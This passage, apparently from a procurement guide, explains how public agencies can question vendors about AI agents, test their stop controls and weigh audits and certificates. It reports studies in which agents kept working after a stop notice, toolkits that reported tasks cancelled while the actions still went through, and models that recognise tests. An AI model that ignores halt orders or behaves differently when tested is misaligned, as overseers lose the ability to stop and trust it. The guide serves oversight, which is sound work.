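The GovAI Coalition intended the form to contain the "nutrition facts" of an AI system (*A Guide to Our Deliverables*, 2024). Procurement officers would require it, and a specialist would use it to judge whether the product met the agency's needs. But the coalition also put completed forms in a searchable registry where agencies could look for products. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies, so the registry also let vendors advertise to many potential customers.

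One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another, when asked for performance metrics, reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", a selling point that doesn't measure whether the reports were correct. Some buyers wanted this kind of answer. One city finance specialist cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

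Vendors also had reasons to hold back. They expected that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they wrote, and small companies without legal departments worried about this most. Many vendors rented their models from upstream providers and had no access to the training data information the form requested. Vendors also gained little by writing more, because the coalition mainly checked that forms were complete and left each agency to judge whether the answers were accurate or useful.

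Questions about stopping avoid some of these difficulties. A vendor can measure how quickly its product stops without help from the model's developer, and the figure gives competitors almost nothing to copy. UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies*, a page in the automation company's public manual, states that changes to its AI settings take effect only after five minutes. A vendor that calls its own delay a trade secret probably hasn't measured it or is unhappy with the result.

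The temptation to advertise remains, though, and a buyer has to counter it by asking for something that a brochure can't supply.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use a FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. One agency's privacy specialist said a vendor had been open because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers recommend combining forms with other checks, such as independent audits, pilots and system testing.

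This is good advice for most of what a buyer wants to know, but it's harder to follow in a competitive tender. Every question is something of a trap when a contract depends on the answer, and procurement rules often limit private talks with one bidder. The buyer also has to turn a vendor's answer about stopping the product into a figure in the contract, which takes more than a good conversation. It could hold open discussions with several vendors before publishing the tender, then put a few strict questions about stopping to all the bidders.

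### Questions whose answers can be checked

Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives a weak and a strong sample answer to every question. It warns vendors to support a phrase like "human in the loop" with "a specific role, control, or evidence." For a tool that drafts emails, the strong answer is that the "Send" button stays disabled until a staff member has edited the text and ticked a box, which anyone with a login could check in a minute.

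Purdue's questionnaire also mentions emergency stop mechanisms. The sample answer there is specific, but it is less convincing because it describes a poor control. Users flag bad responses, and the system pauses automatically if the error rate exceeds 5% in a week. The letter agent would send 4,800 letters in a 40-hour week, so it could send 240 wrong ones without triggering the pause, and many more if claimants didn't complain until later. The answer also doesn't describe any way for staff to stop the product themselves.

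The benefits office could rewrite five common questions as follows:

| Weak question | Better question | Answers that should worry the office |
|---|---|---|
| Is there human oversight? | Show us, in our account, the control that halts a running task, and state the longest stop time you have measured. | "A human is always in the loop"; "it stops instantly"; "contact your account manager" |
| Can customers disable the AI? | List everything that keeps running after our administrator turns the AI off, and state how long the change takes to reach every user. | A bare "yes"; "all AI features", with no list |
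| Can staff override the output? | If we order a halt with 50 letters queued and one case file half changed, what happens to each? | "Staff can ignore the output"; "that wouldn't happen" |
| Does the product keep logs? | Send us the log of a test run with ten letters and ten changes to case files, and state how soon each entry appeared. | A log of prompts and replies only; "available on request" |
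| How do you manage updates? | When did you last change the model, how much notice did customers get, and did you repeat your stop test afterward? | "Updates are automatic"; "our model provider handles testing" |

In the first question, "in our account" means that the office's own staff have permission to use the control. A demonstration on the vendor's account would not establish that. If the office has no account yet, the vendor can set up a trial one. "A running task" rules out a setting that only prevents new tasks from starting. The longest measured time is more useful than the average, because an agent that usually stops in ten seconds but once took an hour could still send 120 letters after a halt order.

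A vendor may admit that it has never measured its stop time. That is a better answer than "instantly", and the office can ask the vendor to run the test before bids close. The office should worry more about a vendor that promises a stop control in a future version. Purdue accepts planned procedures if the vendor describes them and explains how it will check that they work. That is reasonable for a training course or a user guide, but staff can't use a stop control that hasn't been built.

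A "yes" to the second question can be true but misleading. *Global Control of LLMs*, from the security-testing company Bugcrowd, describes a control that disables every feature built on a large language model in one action. It doesn't affect the company's older machine-learning models, which keep making predictions and matches. Bugcrowd explains this openly, but a customer who saw only a "yes" on a questionnaire could easily assume that all the AI was off. At a benefits agency, a control like this might stop the letters while the software that picks who receives them keeps running.

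If the letter agent used a setting with a five-minute delay like UiPath's, ten more letters would go out before the order took effect. The vendor would have used up the office's time limit before dealing with any letters in the queue.

HECVAT Pro warns that some companies build AI so deeply into a product that disabling it would crash the whole application, and that others require several approvals before anyone can use the shutdown. The office can therefore ask what else stops working when the AI is off and how many people must approve a shutdown.

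To answer the third question, the vendor has to treat letters and case files separately, as the office's specification does. For the fourth, a sample log is much better than a description because staff can look for the fields they need. If the log shows that someone asked the agent to "process today's cases" but doesn't list the letters the agent sent, the office knows before signing that it would have to get that information elsewhere.

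The last question is about whether the vendor's earlier answers still apply. A vendor may have tested its stop control carefully in March, then replaced the model or rewritten the queue in June. Asking for the dates of tests and changes shows the office whether this has happened, and whether the vendor learns of its model provider's changes before its customers do.

### Scoring the answers

The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on public procurement, advises buyers to set and weight their criteria before reading any proposals. Otherwise a polished answer on something unimportant can change what the evaluators look for. Buyers that want a formal procedure for scoring vendors can use the engineering association IEEE's standard for buying AI systems, IEEE 3119-2025.

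If the stop control is only a weighted criterion, a vendor with a low price and a good project plan could score zero on it and still win. The office should make the first question pass or fail, and reject any vendor without a control that the office's staff can use, however well it scores elsewhere. The office can then award points for speed, better logs or separate switches for different letters.

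The three-point scale from the FactSheet study works well for those points. Here is how it might apply to three invented answers about stop time:

- **1 point:** "Customers can stop the agent at any time." The answer contains no figure or evidence.
- **2 points:** "The agent stops within two minutes." This is a figure, but the vendor doesn't explain how it was obtained.
- **3 points:** "In 20 tests on version 6.1 in October, with letters queued, the longest time from the click to the last letter was 3 minutes 40 seconds. The logs are attached, and you can repeat the test."

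The third answer gives a slower stop time than the second but deserves a higher score because the office can check it. The scale measures the quality of the evidence, so the office still has to compare the stop time with its five-minute limit. A security certificate attached to the form shouldn't earn points on this scale unless it covers the stop control.

Reviewing a completed HECVAT can take "significant time and expertise", according to EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), the announcement of a webinar on using AI for part of the review. An AI tool could probably pick out answers that lack a figure or a date, but it can't verify a figure from the form alone. A small office would do better to ask five questions and check the answers than to collect 321 answers and skim them.

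It helps to know who wrote the answers and when. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* recommends that the person who knows the product best complete the form. For a question about queued letters, that is more likely to be an engineer than a salesperson. UMass, the Massachusetts public university system, encourages suppliers to keep a completed HECVAT on file so they can respond quickly, but these answers can become outdated. EDUCAUSE closed its central index of completed forms in July 2025, after many of them had gone out of date. The office should require a date and a product version on every answer, and ask for a live demonstration of anything it intends to rely on.

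The winner's answers about stopping should then become part of the contract's specification. The GovAI Coalition's template agreement does something similar by requiring the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. If a vendor wrote "3 minutes 40 seconds" in its bid but objects to a five-minute limit in the contract, the office should ask why while the runner-up's offer is still open.

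## Testing the stop control before accepting the product

If the winning vendor's bid gave a stopping time of 3 minutes 40 seconds, the benefits office can check that figure before it accepts or pays for the letter agent. Two clerks with a trial account, a list of invented claimants and a clock can run a first test in a morning. The specimen clause gives the office the right to run the test and requires the vendor to help. The clerks mostly have to count letters in the office's own mailing system, so they don't need to understand the model.

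They should count there because the vendor's screen can be wrong about whether the agent has stopped. For *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) wrote small programs to test six open-source toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In every toolkit, Khan found at least one arrangement in which the software reported a task as cancelled and the task's action still took place afterwards. The programs used no AI model, so the fault lay in the toolkits. These tests show only that this can happen. A careful vendor can write extra code to prevent it, and the office can find out whether its vendor has done so.

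### A test two clerks can run

The office loads 100 invented cases into the trial account, all with the office's own addresses. It connects the agent to the mailing system, or to an exact copy, and holds back the outgoing post. One clerk will order the halt while the other watches the mailing system. They need to set both computers by the same clock, since a two-minute difference would spoil a five-minute test.

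1. Start the agent and let it reach its normal rate of 120 letters an hour.
2. Draw a number from 5 to 30, and halt the agent that many minutes after the start. Use the setting in the office's own account and write down the time to the second.
3. Write down when each later letter reaches the mailing system. Keep watching for an hour, and look again the next morning.
4. Compare the letters in the mailing system with the agent's log and with the 100 cases.
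5. Give the unfinished cases to the clerks who would take over in a real halt, and time how long they need to produce the first urgent letter.
6. Restart the agent with one type of letter and look for duplicates.

The halt should come at a random moment, because people who choose the moment themselves, including a vendor's engineer giving a demonstration, will tend to choose an easy one. An agent is easier to stop cleanly between letters, when there is nothing to interrupt, than while it is handing over a letter or changing an address.

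Suppose the clerk orders the agent to halt at 10:17. The vendor's screen shows "stopped" four seconds later, but three more letters reach the mailing system, at 10:17:20, 10:18:05 and 10:24:40. The stop time is 7 minutes 40 seconds, so the product has failed. If the clerks had stopped watching at 10:20, they would have recorded 65 seconds and passed it. Checking again the next morning catches work that the agent had scheduled for the evening, or an overnight update that restarted it. The office should then use the longest stop time the clerks measure, instead of the vendor's figure, when it calculates its exposure.

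The agent's log also has to account for all 100 cases. By the end of this trial, the mailing system has received 37 letters. If the log shows 35 sent, 6 held and 57 not started, two letters reached the mailing system without being logged, which is a defect even if the agent stopped quickly.

Staff should run the fallback as part of the test, even though it tends to be less interesting than pressing the stop button and they may want to skip it. They may discover that the letter templates they need are stored inside the product they have just turned off.

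Duplicate actions matter because some toolkits repeat work when they resume. Khan had an agent program perform an action, pause for approval and continue. In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, the action happened a second time. Three other toolkits kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it.

The clerks should also run the task once without a halt. Otherwise they could mistake an agent that had crashed or finished for one that had obeyed. This trial can also expose mistakes in the testers' method. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, searched agents' final messages for words that would show they had noticed a halt. The search found a match in a run with no halt because one of the search words, "recuse", was part of the name of the account the agents were using.

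Some trials will have no clear result, perhaps because the mailing system's log has a gap or a clerk forgot to note the time. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for determining whether an agent has lost all its ways of acting. The result can be yes, no or "indeterminate", and missing evidence always gives "indeterminate", however long the tester has waited. The office can adopt the same rule, and should write it down before the first trial so that nobody argues afterwards that an unclear result should count as a pass.

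### Repeating it when conditions are bad

A halt ordered on a quiet morning by the person who set up the account is about the easiest case to test. The office also needs to know what happens when the system is busy or someone else has to order the halt.

| Repeat the test | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| At peak load, with 500 cases waiting | A longer queue takes longer to stop, or the vendor's server is slow to respond |
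| At 7 p.m. and on a Sunday | Nobody answers the vendor's telephone line, or a scheduled job restarts the agent |
| With the usual administrator absent | The deputy lacks permission, or the login sends a code to the administrator's phone |
| Watching each connected system | Letters stop, but changes to case files continue |

The deputy should get no warning or coaching. If the deputy takes 12 minutes to find the setting, the vendor may still have met its five-minute limit, because the limit starts when someone changes the setting. But the office has learned that it needs better instructions and that it underestimated the time needed to order a halt.

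Each connected system needs its own test because a stop that works for one kind of action can fail for another. Khan found that some tools stopped cleanly when the toolkit ran them one way, but completed their action even after being told to stop when it ran them on a separate "thread", a parallel strand of the program. A buyer can't see which way the vendor chose, and the vendor may have chosen differently for letters and for case files.

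If the office relies on a person to approve certain actions, it should test that control too. Five of Khan's six toolkits can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step went ahead while the program waited, so rejecting the request came too late to stop that action. To check for this, a clerk can leave one request unanswered for ten minutes, watch both systems, and then reject the request.

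Schools and hospitals can use the same test with small changes. A school testing a tutoring agent can invent a pupil and a parent, give the parent an ordinary email account that staff can check, and count the messages that arrive. This works even if the agent and the gradebook come from the same company, because the parent's inbox is outside that company's control.

A hospital has to be more careful. When staff test the agent that pages doctors about dangerous laboratory results, they should use invented patients and have someone ready to phone results to doctors before they begin. They should also record the times of the last page and the first phoned result. If the pages end before the calls start, the stop has failed, no matter how fast it was.

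### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the agent passes 20 trials out of 20. The office might conclude that the stop control always works, but the evidence is weaker than that. If each halt has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

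For 20 trials this comes to about 14%. A product that failed to halt one time in seven would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 20. Twenty successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate that high, though the actual rate may be lower. The table assumes that each trial takes the two clerks 90 minutes and that a working day is seven and a half hours.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Working days |
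|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 1 |
| 20 | 14% | 4 |
| 59 | 5% | 12 |
| 299 | 1% | 60 |

With more than about 30 trials, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A vendor's report may contain a slightly different figure for the same result. For example, Munirathinam gives a range of 0% to 17% for an event that never occurred in 20 trials, because the method used there allows for error at both ends of the range.

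Whether 14% is good enough depends on how often the office expects to halt the agent and how much harm a failed halt would do. At six halts a year, a 14% failure rate would mean nearly one failure a year. That is probably tolerable for letters when the office has a second way to stop the agent, but it would be far too high for an agent that tells patients how much medicine to take. No small buyer will spend 60 working days running 299 trials by hand, but a vendor could automate them and let the buyer repeat a sample.

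The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, which they rarely are. Twenty halts by the same clerk on one morning, with the same short queue, provide little more evidence than one halt. If the control fails only when more than 200 letters are waiting, all 20 trials will succeed, and running more under the same conditions won't reveal the fault.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with a point where the program had to wait for approval. LangGraph runs actions in rounds. Actions in the same round as the approval went ahead during the wait in all 577 cases. Actions that came after the approval, or that belonged to a later round, waited in all 694 cases. Someone who had tested only those 694 cases would have calculated an upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate and missed the failures that occurred every time an action shared a round with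 the approval.

The office should therefore spread its 20 trials over as many different conditions as it can, with more of them in busy periods and at odd hours if that is when it expects to need the control. The 14% then applies to that mixture of conditions, not to any one of them. If only two trials took place on a Sunday, for example, the office would still know very little about how reliably the control works on Sundays.

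A buyer learns more from a single failure than from many of these successes. One late letter disproves the vendor's promise that no letter would leave after five minutes, and it gives the engineers something to investigate. The vendor may well point out that 19 out of 20 is a good score, and one failure in 20 raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 14% to 22%. But if the failure came in the only trial at peak load, the control may fail at peak load every time.

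The clerks should try to reproduce the failure before the vendor repairs anything. If they can make it happen three times in a row and it stops happening after the repair, the vendor has probably found the cause. If nobody can reproduce it, a successful trial after the repair is only weak evidence that the problem is fixed. The repair also changes the product, so the count of successful trials starts again from zero.

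### How often agents stop when asked

The procedure uses a setting because an instruction to the agent is much less reliable. In Munirathinam's test, agents had the routine job of checking a server's health and received a notice to stop after their first or second command. None of the 40 agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, most of the remaining job.

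How the notice arrived affected whether the agents mentioned it, but not whether they stopped. None of 20 agents acknowledged it when it appeared among the results of a command. All 20 acknowledged it when it arrived as a message in the conversation, but they kept working. On the same job, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice was among the results.

In a further experiment with six models and a simulated task, agents stopped on request in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. Munirathinam then added software outside the model that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 trials and never stopped a run by mistake. This kind of control is preferable because it doesn't depend on the model's decision, though Munirathinam acknowledges that, for the same reason, the software could hardly have failed.

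Vendors have newer models now, so a buyer shouldn't treat these percentages as a forecast. But the results differed between models on the same job, so a buyer can't assume anything about the model in its own product.

Other research examines interruptions short of a full stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a benchmark of web tasks in which users add to, revise or partly withdraw a request while the agent is working. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests five model families by interrupting them with time limits or new information. Models that did well on uninterrupted tasks did not necessarily do well when interrupted, and the paper concludes that interruptibility needs its own evaluation. A vendor's high accuracy score therefore does not show that its agent handles interruptions well.

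The clerks can still type "stop" into the chat window in one trial, since a flustered colleague may do that one day. They should also try the same message from an account with no authority over the agent. Perez notes that agents may obey a stop from someone who isn't entitled to give one, and a claimant shouldn't be able to halt everyone's letters by replying to an email. Neither trial should count towards acceptance.

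### Stop controls the buyer holds itself

The office can also use its own systems to stop the agent, by revoking the agent's login, removing some of its permissions, or cutting its connection to the records or the mail. Perez points out that such measures work whatever the model produces. They are also easier to verify than the vendor's setting, because the office runs the systems that hold the evidence.

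| Control | How staff can check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's login to the mailing system | The system refuses the next letter and records the attempt | Letters it has already accepted, sessions still open, other logins |
| Remove permission to change case files | The agent tries to change an invented case and fails | Changes it has half made, copies of files it has read |
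| Cut the connection to email | Nothing more arrives through that connection | Messages that the vendor sends from its own servers |

A refused attempt is particularly good evidence that the stop control works. If the office revokes the login at 11:00 and the mailing system records a refusal every 30 seconds afterward, the agent is still trying to send letters and can't. If the system records neither letters nor refusals, the agent may have stopped or may be using another route, so the clerks need to look further.

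The product may still be able to act by other routes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal for governing agents, cites the observation that stopping an agent may mean intervening on each of its sub-agents, the helpers to which it passes parts of a job. Under the proposal, revoking an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential derived from that authority, but ordinary office systems may not do this. The clerks can ask the vendor for a list of every login the product uses and compare it with the active logins in their own systems. They can then revoke the main login and check whether any of the others still works.

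A mailing system that stores recent permissions, as OpenAI's internal system does, may keep accepting letters for a while after a permission is withdrawn. The clerks should measure this delay the same way they measure the vendor's stop time.

Zhu and Wang describe how an office could revoke an agent's login and wrongly believe it had stopped the agent. The agent places a job in another company's queue. The operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the login, and sees the program close. All three signs are genuine, but the other company has already accepted the job and can still carry it out. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action got through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that only withdrew the agent's authority at its source. In two other runs, an added barrier at the receiving system blocked the action.

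For the benefits office, that barrier is a held queue in its own mailing system. It stops letters that the system accepted before anyone revoked the login, if they haven't yet gone to the printer.

None of these controls reaches the vendor's servers. If the agent has read 5,000 case files, revoking its access doesn't retrieve any copies the vendor has kept. The agent may also keep drafting letters it can't send, which is harmless unless the vendor charges per letter. The problem is more serious if the product can send email from the vendor's servers, because messages could still go out. The clerks can test for this by giving one invented claimant a private email address and checking whether anything arrives after they cut the connection.

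Revoking all of an agent's access at once can leave transactions half-finished, such as a change of address it has begun. The office can avoid most of these by revoking the mailing login first and leaving access to case files for another five minutes. That order would be wrong if the fault were in the agent's changes to case files.

The agent also needs logins that nothing else uses. Zhu and Wang warn that cutting off a shared worker can stop legitimate work that somebody else ordered. If the letter agent shares a login with the office's appointment reminders, the duty manager will hesitate to revoke it.

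### Where testing from outside runs out

Some faults are too rare for clerks to find. Khan calculates that something that happens in 3% of runs has about a 4.8% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and few offices will do 100. A fault that needs a particular combination of conditions, such as the last working day of the month and a slow payment system, could fail to appear in the first two weeks however many trials are run. Asking the vendor which conditions have caused trouble for other customers would probably find more of these faults than running ten more halts.

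A benefits office can't make an upstream provider such as a cloud host fail, but it can imitate part of the effect by blocking the vendor's connection for ten minutes in the middle of a task. The clerks order a halt while the connection is down, then restore the connection and check whether the system sends the waiting letters. They can also ask the vendor to cut the trial account off from the underlying model and show that the stop control still works.

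The office will have to repeat its tests after launch, because updates limit how long a result stays valid. A change of model can matter even if the vendor leaves the stop control alone. Khan gave several models ten tasks and counted how often they requested an action that needed approval together with another action, a combination that defeats the approval pause. GPT-4o did this in 75% of runs on one clean-up task and never on a transfer task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 34% of runs on the transfer task and never on the clean-up task. Replacing one model with the other would have moved the weakness to a different task, which the buyer's old tests might not have covered. Monitoring can change too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems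 possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to write, reports that models can often recognise a test and might behave differently in one. Clerks can make their invented cases as realistic as possible, with ordinary names and the usual missing documents. They should also rely most on controls that don't involve the model, because a mailing system that blocks the agent's login will do so whether or not the model has recognised the test.

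## What audits and certificates can prove

A vendor that does not want clerks to halt its agent on a Sunday may offer the benefits office a certificate instead. An outside expert's certificate is better evidence than a tally kept by two clerks for questions such as how the vendor protects passwords. But most certificates show only that a vendor follows a procedure, and the office needs to know whether the letters stop when clerks halt the agent.

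Suppose an auditor visits the letter agent's vendor and finds a written procedure for emergency shutdowns, the name of the engineer in charge and signed records of three drills. This is real evidence about the company, and a vendor that couldn't produce it would be a worrying choice. But forty letters could still have gone out after each drill without anyone counting them. To find that out, the auditor would have to halt the agent and watch the mailing system, as the clerks did.

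### What each certificate covers

Vendors probably offer a SOC 2 report more often than any other document. In it, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. The report always covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add other subjects, such as privacy or "processing integrity" (whether the system does its work completely and accurately). A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Type 2 is better evidence, but the firm tests only the controls the vendor has described, so the report won't cover a stop control unless the vendor has described one. The report may also leave out the cloud host and the model's developer.

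A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as a podcast from the Journal of Accountancy explains. A buyer therefore has to read the report, because it can list controls that failed their tests. Many buyers probably don't read it. Chio, the chief executive of the software company Coverbase, writes that once a vendor hands over its report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on."

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. A vendor could earn one without measuring how long it takes to stop its product.

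AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to what the office needs. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025, with more than 50 controls in six areas, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Open Cybersecurity, an unofficial guide to the standard, summarises the control on human intervention as accessible controls that let the end user pause, stop or redirect the agent. LatticeFlow AI describes it more loosely, as mechanisms for user feedback and human intervention to deal with harmful outputs "promptly". A form for reporting bad letters might largely meet the looser version, and neither version sets a time limit. A buyer that receives an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask how the auditor checked this control, and whether anyone stopped a running agent.

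The first certificates may not tell a benefits office much. The accounting firm KPMG obtained one for an internal agent that interviews its staff by voice. That agent can be stopped mid-interview without leaving letters in the post, which may not be true of an agent that handles benefits. A KPMG executive also told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". More certificates are coming. The accountants' professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), is piloting an assurance service for AI systems and agents with AIUC, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

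AIUC also has an unusual mix of interests. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification services for AI agents. There is a good argument for combining these services, because an insurer that pays for damage done by certified agents will lose money if its standard is lax. But a young company also needs vendors to sign up, and it may feel that pressure years before the claims arrive. It helps that outside firms carry out the audits. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists BDO and Grant Thornton among the other auditors.

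| Evidence | What someone examines | Who pays | Does it cover a stop control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's security controls, and any others it adds | The vendor | Only if the vendor has described one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | The vendor | It may cover the procedure, but it doesn't show that a product halts |
| EU conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk product meets the AI Act | The vendor, which usually does the check itself | Yes, as part of human oversight, once those rules apply |
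| AIUC-1 certificate | More than 50 controls on an AI agent | The vendor | Yes, through the control on human intervention |
| Planned Joint Commission and CHAI certification | How a hospital governs AI | The hospital, if it works like accreditation | Not a core recommendation in the guidance so far |
| GovRAMP authorisation | The security of a cloud product | The vendor | Only in a separate addendum that the vendor fills in |

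The hospital scheme would assess the buyer, so its certificate would provide little evidence about any one product. In every other row, the vendor pays for evidence about itself, and where an outside firm does the work, the vendor usually chooses the firm. Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and this can work, but only if someone checks the auditors.

### The allegations against Delve

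In 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of fraud. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the client alleged that Delve had generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were fronts for foreign certification mills. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a further allegation that the audit firms had approved reports without properly testing anything.

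Delve's founders deny this. They called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots. According to Inc., the company said its customers' reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

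The accusation against Delve is anonymous and the company disputes it, so it doesn't establish fraud. But according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits, and admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Some of its customers had therefore presumably been showing buyers reports from auditors that Delve later removed. Delve's clients include companies that handle patients' data, and IANS warns that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it, so a hospital that relied on one might still be held responsible.

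The AICPA has concerns about SOC 2 that don't depend on who is right about Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, as saying some firms rely too much on outside software and too little on their own judgment. Accounting firms review each other's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA warned these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as an implausibly quick audit, they may pull about five files and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

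A state purchasing office that holds reports from dozens of vendors could make the same comparison in an afternoon. Shared template wording is harmless, but an auditor who found exactly the same risks in a payroll product and a letter-writing agent probably didn't examine either closely.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. An independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

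The law requires a simple measurement, so it is a fair test of how an audit duty works when the arithmetic is easy, though it doesn't deal with stopping a product. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

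In the first large study, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether the 95% of employers without a published audit report broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it has an audit and won't publish it. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

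The reports that employers did publish looked remarkably good, with 96% of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Employers may be publishing good results and hiding bad ones, since evidence of discrimination could attract lawsuits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may advise companies that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines could reach at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more. The idea that employers hide bad results is an inference from the pattern, as the students couldn't see what had been withheld.

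For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) then collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

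Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race. In the example above, suppose another 40 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. The audit would still report 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.57. This case is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it excluded every stop test with a gap in the log from its results.

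In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the consumer department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

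The comptroller's staff also reread the published audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving matters such as the quality of the audit and the independence of the auditor. All 32 companies had published something, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

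The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all 17 potential violations. Even if most of the 17 were not real violations, the department would have missed several problems. It had also skipped its own formal workbook and rarely asked the city's technology office for help. A school that accepts an audit report but has nobody to read it is even less likely to spot a weak one.

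### Why buyers rarely use their own audit rights

A buyer that distrusts a vendor's certificate can ask for a right to audit the product. However, *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which technical complexity and poor cooperation from vendors made contractual audit rights practically meaningless.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to an audit. For a village school with forty licences, a specialist's fee could easily exceed the price of the product. Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a vendor can agree to an audit and still refuse to disclose the parts that matter. Small buyers can't do much about a refusal when a few large companies dominate the market, as McConvey and colleagues say they do in education.

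Even a cooperative vendor may have little evidence to share if it rents its model from another company. Wright and colleagues note that neither an employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the developer's training data or the workings of its system. Kuehnert and colleagues describe an earlier study based on public records requests to 42 American agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as what data the developers had used to train them.

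An agency may also be tempted not to audit its letter agent, because if it found a serious fault it would have to act, perhaps in the middle of a busy month with no replacement ready. Wright and colleagues discuss the same temptation among employers, which they call "deliberate ignorance". Setting a date for each audit in the contract would help, since officials would then have to explain why they had skipped one.

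A stop test avoids most of these obstacles, so a small buyer that can negotiate only one right should choose the right to halt the product and count what happens, rather than the right to inspect it.

### What a buyer can do with outputs alone

Seeing only a product's outputs is enough for a stop test, but it is a serious handicap for many other purposes. McConvey and colleagues studied this using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses an "early warning system" to predict which new students won't finish their courses, so that advisers can contact them. The software it bought chooses the predictive model automatically, and staff can't select a different one.

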